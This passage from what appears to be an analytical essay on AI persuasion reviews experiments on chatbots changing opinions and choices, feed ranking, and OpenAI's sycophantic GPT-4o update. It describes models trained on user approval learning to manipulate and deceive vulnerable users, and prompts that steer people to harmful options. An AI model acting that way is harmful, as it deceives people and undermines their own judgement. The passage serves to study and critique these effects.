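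Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately after the chatbot argued for leniency and was 6.8 at the follow-up. The chatbot argued for a stricter view with only 26 of them, and their average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral conversations.

This study is small, and its chatbot argued high ratings down and low ratings up. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle of a scale anyway when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated both chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. That inference is weak, since someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still like whoever makes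 it. The researchers did not try to change anyone's mind back, so the results show that the effect can last, but not that it is hard to undo.

The pension firm would also have trouble putting things right if it tried. It cannot identify the 30,000 savers whose choices the chatbot changed, so it would have to invite all 330,000 savers who made a choice to reconsider. Some of the 30,000 would decline because the chatbot had persuaded them. If the firm then argued with them until they gave way, it would be using persuasion again. By contrast, a hospital can treat someone injured by a car without first changing their opinion of the car.

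### Differences of kind and of degree

People who oversee weapons and cars can also trust the machine too much. Abbink and colleagues describe a drone pilot who has a split second to decide on a strike and relies heavily on the system's recommendation. Medicine has the same problem. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments on medical decisions. Participants followed incorrect AI suggestions and picked up the AI's biases less when the researchers emphasised the system's risk of error rather than its accuracy.

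If persuasion includes any communication that changes beliefs, a drone system that makes recommendations to its pilot is both a persuasive system and part of a weapon, and its overseers have to deal with both sets of problems. But giving the pilot a false belief is only one way the harm could happen, since a weapon could strike the same people with no pilot involved. A chatbot advising someone about her savings can persuade her only by affecting what she believes or chooses. Investigators can also compare the pilot's belief with what was on the ground, while some of the saver's questions, such as how much risk to accept, have no correct answer.

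Some persuasion leads to a clear moment of decision, such as when a saver confirms a transfer or a voter marks a ballot. A firm could hold every transfer for a week, which would work rather like a brake and would probably prevent some losses, but it would do less for a saver who remained convinced all week. Other effects, such as a user coming to judge a colleague more harshly, involve no step that anyone could delay.

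Physical harm can be statistical too. The UN rules require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, and one crash cannot show that a model falls short of this. If automated cars had 330 crashes on a set of journeys where human drivers would have had 300, then by the same arithmetic as before, the automation made the difference in at least 1 in 11 of the crashes. Investigators can often say more about a particular crash, because the recorder may show that the car failed to brake for someone in plain view. But if a factory's fumes raise a town's cancer cases from 300 to 330, there may be no such evidence, and doctors may be unable to say whose illness the factory caused.

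In both cases, therefore, it is hard to tell who was affected, but it is harder in the pension case. A doctor can diagnose every cancer patient in the town, while a saver who bought the wrong fund may never learn that she lost anything.

Persuasion thus differs from weapons and cars by degree in visibility, timing, scale, privacy and reversibility, and in some cases the usual difference is reversed. A chatbot that invents a past investment return leaves the false figure in its log, while a secret military strike may leave no public record. Operators of persuasive systems can address these problems with methods from road safety, such as recorders, incident reports and comparisons with a baseline.

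Overseeing persuasion differs in kind from overseeing a weapon or a car because persuasion works through the target's own decision. It also differs in kind when users oversee their own conversations, because they have to rely on the same judgement that the system is influencing. For a reviewer at the firm, this second difference is one of degree, since a reviewer can see less of the argument, take breaks from it or check its claims against other sources. Better records would not remove the first difference. Even with a complete log and a reliable estimate of the 30,000 extra choices, the firm would still have to judge whether its chatbot had given those savers good reasons or had worn them down.

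## Which human decisions determine how strongly a system persuades?

In the earlier example, the pension chatbot raised the share of savers who chose the firm's fund from 30% to 33%. Decisions about the model's training or its system prompt could have made that increase larger or smaller. Some of these decisions are meant to persuade, but others, such as favoring replies that customers seem to like, can make a system more persuasive unintentionally.

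### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest comparison of deliberate methods of making AI more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to change people's minds on 707 issues, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

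After a language model learns from a vast body of text, its developer adjusts how it responds to people, a stage called post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training meant to increase persuasion. In one, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. In the other, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive.

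This second method added 2.3 points to the effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to commercial models, whose developers had already done extensive post-training. The largest gain from post-training was 51%.

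Model size mattered less. The researchers estimate that a model trained with ten times the computing power of the largest models of early 2025 would be 1.6 points more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. OpenAI had changed the post-training between them, in ways that outsiders could not see and that may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

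Post-training is normally the designer's decision. The pension firm's chatbot could become more persuasive after the AI company updates the model, even if the firm doesn't change its prompt. But a firm that downloads an open model and trains it on its own sales conversations takes over part of the designer's role, and the result for Llama suggests that it would not need a very large model to do this.

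### Instructions, facts and accuracy

An operator can change a model's behaviour much more cheaply by rewriting its prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight prompts. The simplest, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinions by 8.3 points. One that asked for facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the simplest prompt, including "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

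Personalisation had little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. The designer could personalise a chatbot through training, and the operator could do so by putting customer records in the prompt. For political arguments of this kind, at least, either method would increase persuasion less than a good general instruction.

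The information prompt seems to have worked by increasing the number of factual claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the number of claims may not fully explain the information prompt's effect.

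More of those claims were wrong. The researchers had an AI model with web search rate 466,769 claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under the other prompts to 62% under the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Training with the reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate.

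The false claims do not appear to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, although the experiments do not show why.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation. It moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

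If these results about politics also hold for pensions, telling the pension firm's chatbot to support its advice with plenty of facts could give savers more false statements than a vaguer instruction would. A well-meaning manager might still choose that instruction, thinking it the honest way to promote the fund. The manager controls the instruction, but how often the model invents things in response depends largely on how the AI company trained it.

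The researchers paid people to take part, and busy savers might not read 25 claims about a fund. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants also retained only between 36% and 42% of the immediate change. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object more generally that most experiments in this field measure short-term changes of attitude in surveys and ignore what people think they are talking to. In transcripts from an earlier study, they found people who resisted a chatbot because they considered it naive or gullible, an impression that neither the designer nor the operator fully controls.

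### Getting people to act

A sales manager cares whether savers transfer their money, and changing their opinions may not lead them to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this difference between opinion and action with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Chatbots tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Only people who went to a separate website and entered their name and email address counted as having signed.

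Persuasion raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral conversation. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, the prompt that asked for information about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Persuasion increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause and changed opinions mainly among those who did not.

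In the pension firm's case, this suggests that an operator's choice of goal may matter more than its choice of technique. A prompt written to explain the fund would mainly affect sceptical savers, while one written to complete transfers might mainly affect savers who already liked the fund but had not got round to buying it. However, signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to higher-stakes decisions.

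In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) study a situation closer to a sale. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, which they would then receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. In one condition, readers used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. In another, they used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In a third, the researchers told the same chatbot to persuade readers to choose sponsored books.

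| Condition | Readers who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

If readers had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference to the share who did, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled it. The instruction made the difference for at least about 56% of the readers who chose a sponsored book (34.4 of every 61.2), compared with 9% in the earlier pension fund example, by the same calculation.

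The operator can change how strongly a system persuades just by adding an instruction. Choosing a different supplier would have done little to protect the readers, since Salvi and colleagues used five leading models from different companies and found no significant differences between the models within any condition. All five designers had released a model that would follow such an instruction, and any of them could have tried to train it to refuse.

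An operator that hides its system's persuasion also makes it less effective. When Salvi and colleagues instructed the model to be subtle, readers correctly identified sponsored books less often, but fewer chose them. Persuaded readers did not seem to think they had chosen a worse book. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, roughly a third of readers kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points among readers who had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

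### Assistants with a hidden goal

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so a reader who took one was not necessarily worse off. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could lead people to options that were bad for them. Their 233 participants worked through imaginary situations and discussed each with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. Some had to make purchases, such as a fitness tracker within a set budget, and others had to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

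Each situation came with one option that best suited the stated needs and three that were harmful in different ways. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but costly subscription fees. A neutral assistant had instructions to help the user. A manipulative assistant had one of the harmful options as a hidden target, and its prompt offered 100 points for steering the user to that option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the best one. A third assistant had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

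Sabour and colleagues counted how often people moved to a harmful option after the conversation, including those who moved from one harmful option to another. In the financial situations, they report 62.3% with the manipulative assistant and 35.8% with the neutral one in their abstract, but 61.4% and 28.3% in their results section, so the gap is either about 27 or about 33 percentage points. In the emotional situations, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%, a gap of about 30 points.

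The list of tactics made almost no difference to these shares, which were 59.6% for purchases and 41.5% for emotional problems. Sabour and colleagues' conclusion that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm goes a little too far, because the prompt for the simpler manipulative assistant also told it to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, and gave it the user's personality traits. The pension firm's line about favouring its own fund is much milder than that prompt. Still, the result suggests that an operator needs no expertise in psychology to write a manipulative prompt.

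The choices were imaginary and nobody lost money, so people may have taken less care than they would with their savings. They had little sense of being misled. In the financial situations, 86.8% of those who used the simpler manipulative assistant called it helpful. As in the book experiment and Google DeepMind's study, the person who writes the prompt sets the hidden goal. The designer decides, through training, whether the model will pursue it.

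### Ranking a feed

The company that designs a social network's ranking system usually also operates it. For a long time, outsiders needed that company's cooperation to test the effects of a different ranking. Several research groups have since found ways to run such tests without the company's help.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X as people opened the site. The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension then pushed these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of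 them for others.

Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards people in the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Exposure to these posts fell by 91% in the first group but rose by only 23%, or about 11 extra posts a day, in the second. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a fairly small change in ranking can have an effect. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

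A larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. They assigned 9,386 people either to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives. One promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another also demoted insults and outrage. The others replaced some political posts with ones that would appeal to both parties or that defied political stereotypes, or added news from credible sources.

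On average, the five alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties very slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. They could change feeds only on desktop computers. They expect a platform could achieve more by changing the ranking for everyone, since that would also change what people choose to post.

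Platforms might resist such a change if it reduced the time people spend on them. Participants spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. A company could therefore make its feed a little less divisive with a modest drop in use, and perhaps no drop on X. The company decides whether to do so, because users normally cannot change the ranking formula.

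Users may, however, be able to turn the ranking off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this setting on X. In the summer of 2023, American users were randomly assigned to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and 4,965 people completed the study after about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

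Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the algorithm having shown people posts by conservative activists, whom some users began to follow and kept following after it was turned off. Users could turn off the ranking, but it had already changed what their chronological feed contained. About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, before the study began, so most had already been exposed to the algorithm before any switch. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users in ways that affected how they responded.

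### When changing the user pays

A company may reward its system for changing people's opinions or tastes without ever asking it to. The advertising system described earlier considered one click at a time. A designer can instead train a system to maximise its total reward over a longer period, for example the amount a person watches in a month.

Suppose that in each round *t*, a feed shows a user some content *a*ₜ. The reward, perhaps minutes watched, depends on the content and on the user's current preferences, *p*ₜ. Over *T* rounds, the system maximises

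total reward = *r*(*p*₁, *a*₁) + *r*(*p*₂, *a*₂) + … + *r*(*p*ₜ, *a*ₜ), ending with round *t* = *T*.

The user's preferences are part of the "state", the situation in which the system acts. What the system shows in one round may change those preferences in the next.

Suppose the feed can show content A or content B. The user already likes A, which earns 5 in every round and does not change their preferences. B earns only 3 in each of the first two rounds, but watching it changes the user's preferences, so B earns 8 in every round from the third onward.

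- Ten rounds of A: 10 × 5 = 50
- Ten rounds of B: (2 × 3) + (8 × 8) = 6 + 64 = 70

A system that maximises reward over one round picks A, because 5 is more than 3. One that maximises reward over ten rounds and must choose between these two plans picks B, because 70 is more than 50. B earns more only because it changes the user's preferences. If they had stayed the same, ten rounds of B would have earned 30.

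The designer's choice of period therefore decides which content the user sees.

| Rounds counted | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | A |
| 4 | 20 | 22 | B |
| 10 | 50 | 70 | B |

Designers often make later rewards count for less, and how much less can change which option the system picks. If each round counts half as much as the one before, ten rounds of A are worth about 10.0 and ten rounds of B about 8.5, so the system picks A again. If each round counts 90% as much, A is worth about 32.6 and B about 42.6, so the system picks B. An engineer might choose between these settings to make training more stable or to reduce subscription cancellations, without thinking about users' preferences.

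The system can do this without a concept of persuasion. It only needs some way to learn that B leads to more minutes watched later, for example from records of users who have watched B for several rounds. The calculation also doesn't show that the user is worse off. The numbers could be the same for someone who sits through two dull evenings of jazz and comes to love it as for someone who gradually comes to enjoy being angry, because the reward counts only minutes watched.

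A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the user's preferences have changed. In this example, any penalty above 2.5 in each of the last eight rounds would make A the better choice. But the designer would first have to measure the change and then decide whether to discourage the love of jazz as well.

A system that looks only one round ahead can still change people as a side effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how ranking posts by engagement and personalising the results can make an audience more polarised over time. The experiment on X provides some evidence that feeds change the conditions they later operate in, since the accounts people followed affected what they saw afterwards. It does not show that X rewarded its algorithm for this, or that the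 algorithm looked many rounds ahead.

### Training on users' approval

Chatbots can learn to influence people in a simpler way, from rewards that arrive immediately. Many products let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings in training. People may give a thumbs-up because a reply helped them or because it told them what they wanted to hear.

In a 2024 paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, in tasks such as giving personal advice and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to win approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to target them and behaved well with the rest. Using another AI model to filter out bad replies during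 training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the experiment showed that this kind of training could produce manipulation and deception, but not how often it would do so with real customers.

A milder version of the problem soon appeared in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

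OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's staff choose the signals and how much weight each one gets.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably worsened the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable replies. This is OpenAI's own account,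 and the company did not publish an experiment separating the effects of each change.

In the toy example, B yields a reward only after the user has changed. A flattering reply can get a thumbs-up immediately, so a designer would not have prevented the April problem by making the system look only one round ahead. The decisions that mattered were whether to count approval as a sign of quality and how much weight to give it.

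OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The model generally did well on the company's standard behaviour tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their responses with those of other users. Those who received the new model seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well on both.

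None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. They released it, and OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

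The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, a quick fix that reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI designed and operated ChatGPT, so it could use both remedies itself. The pension firm could rewrite its own prompt, but it would depend on the AI company for an earlier version of the model.

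Restoring the old model did not undo any effect the new one had already had on users. OpenAI did not report how many people changed their beliefs or acted on the model's encouragement in those few days, so the size of the effect is unknown. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have been enough to delay the April update.

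## Whose reasons should a system follow if it can change them?

A system meets the tracking condition only if a change in the person's reasons would change how it acts. A persuasive system can reach agreement with a person by adapting to her reasons, or by talking her into reasons that suit what it was already going to do. In the second case, agreement rises but the system is no more responsive to her than before.

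### Agreement without responsiveness

Suppose a saver tells the pension chatbot that she wants to be able to withdraw her money if her mother needs care. The firm's fund locks savings away until retirement, but the chatbot recommends it and spends half an hour describing poverty in old age. By the end she says her main aim is a secure retirement, which the fund serves well. An employee who read only the last few messages would see advice that fitted her aims.

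Comparing a saver's stated aims before and after she talks to a firm's chatbot would show that they changed, but not whether anything went wrong. An honest adviser might also have changed her mind, by pointing out that her savings account already covers her mother's care. The firm also has to find out what the chatbot would have told a saver with other aims, such as leaving money to her children. If it would recommend the firm's fund whatever the saver's aims, its advice does not depend on them.

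A hypothetical comparison shows how widely agreement and responsiveness can differ. Two chatbots each advise 100 savers. In each group, the firm's fund suits the aims of 40 savers, and a rival fund with easy withdrawals suits the other 60. Chatbot A bases its recommendations on what savers want, makes a fair number of mistakes and changes nobody's aims. Chatbot B recommends the firm's fund to everyone and persuades 30 of the 60 to adopt aims that the fund serves.

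| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the firm's fund to savers it suits | 28 of 40 (70%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Recommends the firm's fund to savers it does not suit | 18 of 60 (30%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Advice fits the saver's aims before the conversation | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Advice fits the saver's aims after the conversation | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The two chatbots would score equally on a survey at the end of the conversation. Only the top two rows of the table show that A's advice depends on what savers want and B's does not.

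A subtler chatbot could pass a careless version of this test. It might steer every saver towards worrying about old age, then recommend whichever fund fitted the aims she had by then. If she still insisted on easy withdrawals, it would recommend the rival fund. Employees posing as savers would probably miss the steering, because they would stick to the aims in their script. The firm would have to follow people who can really be persuaded, from their first message to their last, to find it.

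Even then, a chatbot that leads everyone to the same conclusion may be doing nothing wrong. If the state does not guarantee a fund, for example, savers should all end up knowing that, whatever they believed at first. So applying the test requires a view about which of a person's reasons ought to count.

### Why a better measure of satisfaction does not help

The video feed in the earlier example counted minutes watched, which is a poor measure of what anyone values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a better measure would not solve the problem. The paper models a person as having a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. Each state comes with its own way of scoring what the AI does.

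In one example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob does not want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later exposure at +100. The total is zero after two rounds, and from the third round on it is higher than if the AI had left him alone. So an AI that maximises what Bob cares about at each moment still does best by changing him.

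Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best according to every version of the person the AI could bring about. As in the earlier example of the viewer who comes to love jazz, we cannot tell from the numbers whether the change is good. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for choosing between the versions and found that each either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system can do very little.

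### The reasons she started with

One answer is that the system should follow the reasons a person had before the conversation. The system did not influence those reasons, so it cannot improve its score by changing them. People sometimes ask for this themselves. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Her instruction would be pointless if the assistant gave in whenever she wavered.

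Applied strictly, though, the standard leaves no room for users to learn. A saver who knew nothing about fees before the chat would have to receive advice that ignored them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have begun to question them. They call this lock-in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to draw him back to conspiracy theories whenever he began to lose interest.

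The standard also does not reliably prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, unhappy.

A variant uses the reasons the person would have come to hold without the AI. This allows for some growth, but the pension firm could estimate such a baseline only for savers as a group. It also rules out help that takes someone further than they would have got alone, which is what people want from a good teacher. The saver's opening aims had also already been shaped by outside influences, and may owe a good deal to last month's advertisements. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point to decades of psychological research showing that context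 shapes even the choices people regard as most their own.

### The reasons she has now

A system has a strong reason to go by what a user currently wants, because the person making the decision today is the one who has to live with it. A customer would resent an adviser who overruled her by quoting what she said last spring. Acting on current wishes also makes a system easier to understand. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an assistant that does so may need to explain itself less, because the user can more easily see why it did what it did.

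Bob's AI, however, met this standard perfectly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come close to using the same standard, since each click reflects what the user likes at that moment. Burr and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the software then treats a preference it helped to create as information about the user. Kuilman and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, in which an assistant that copies someone's present desires does not detect that those desires are drifting, or keeps the person in a routine that serves them badly.

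### What she would want if she knew more

Many people who worry about both standards turn to informed or idealised preferences, meaning what the person would want with more time, more knowledge and clearer thinking. This works well in the case of the state guarantee. The saver wants the fund because of a false belief, and a better-informed version of her would not want it for that reason, so the chatbot should correct the belief. This standard also allows good arguments to change her mind without giving credit to frightening ones.

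A problem arises when the system has to work out what this better-informed person wants. Kuilman and colleagues note that "what I really want" could mean what someone's behaviour reveals, what they say, or what they would choose if rational and informed, and that the system must turn one of these into actions. Suppose the chatbot moves the saver into a cautious fund because it predicts that, on reflection, she would worry about losing her job. If she finds this odd, she cannot easily tell whether the prediction reflects something she missed or is a mistake.

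Kuilman and colleagues see two ways to respond, both with drawbacks. The user could question the assistant until its choice made sense, but that would take much of the time the assistant was supposed to save, and they doubt that checking an inferred preference is much quicker than inferring it. Or she could accept that she will not fully understand the choice, which weakens her ability to step in when something goes wrong. Tracing is weakened as well as tracking because, they argue, buying a service and accepting its licence agreement does not give someone the capacity to carry responsibility for what it does.

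How serious this is depends on what the system idealises. The saver can look up whether the state guarantees a fund, but not whether a wiser version of herself would care less about her children's inheritance, and a firm with a fund to sell has an interest in the answer. A persuasive system can also make its prediction come true, because if the chatbot tells her often enough what she would want on reflection, she may come to want it.

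### What she would endorse afterwards

Another standard lets the person judge the influence once she knows how it worked. The saver would learn that the firm had told the chatbot to favour the firm's own fund, and that talk of poverty had swayed her more than any figure. If she still endorsed her new aims, they would count. This standard permits learning, since few people resent having heard a good argument, and it seems to exclude tricks that work only when people are unaware of them.

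Bonicalzi and colleagues contrast two families of theory in the long debate about what makes a choice someone's own. On "internalist" accounts, people act autonomously when they act from motives they recognise as theirs. Manipulation is a problem for these accounts because a thorough manipulator also makes people recognise the implanted motives as their own. "Externalist" accounts require that people respond to reasons that others could recognise as good ones, and often that their motives have an acceptable history. These accounts handle manipulation better, but it is hard to specify which histories are acceptable without being arbitrary, because everyone's motives have causes.

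Asking for endorsement *after disclosure* borrows from both, and how much the disclosure adds is partly an empirical question. Without it, the standard is the worst of those discussed so far. Carroll and colleagues find that when a system is judged only by a person's final view, nothing limits how it changes that view, and a single round is enough to make manipulating Bob worthwhile. They see a similar problem in chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished replies, which may encourage flattery. Disclosure may add only a little. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, revealing which books were sponsored only slightly lowered the share of persuaded readers who kept theirs. That could mean most of them really liked the book, or that the persuasion outlasted the disclosure.

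### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o was a rough public test of later endorsement. Many users who had talked to the model for a year or more said loudly that they wanted it back.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put that at about 100,000 people, while The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* suggested the number could be several times higher.

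This time the company did not relent. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, and a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October. Campaigners also disputed the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and free users could not select GPT-4o. They had a point, because a company that sets the default cannot treat the resulting usage as a plain record of what people want.

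On one reading, the protests express reasons that deserve respect. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something like one, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One person whose creative business used it as a partner called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to not being given a choice.

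Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts that used the campaign's hashtag up to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two headings. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some socially isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from a friendly chatbot, and that for the most attached users losing it "is the loss of a relationship".

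On the other reading, the attachment is an effect of the product and is weak evidence of whether the product was good for anyone. OpenAI had made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, partly by training it on users' approval. 量子位 reports that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accused the model of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, cites one researcher who regards the attachment itself as a safety concern and warns that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The study interprets the campaign as a grief reaction driven by attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the newer models were less capable.

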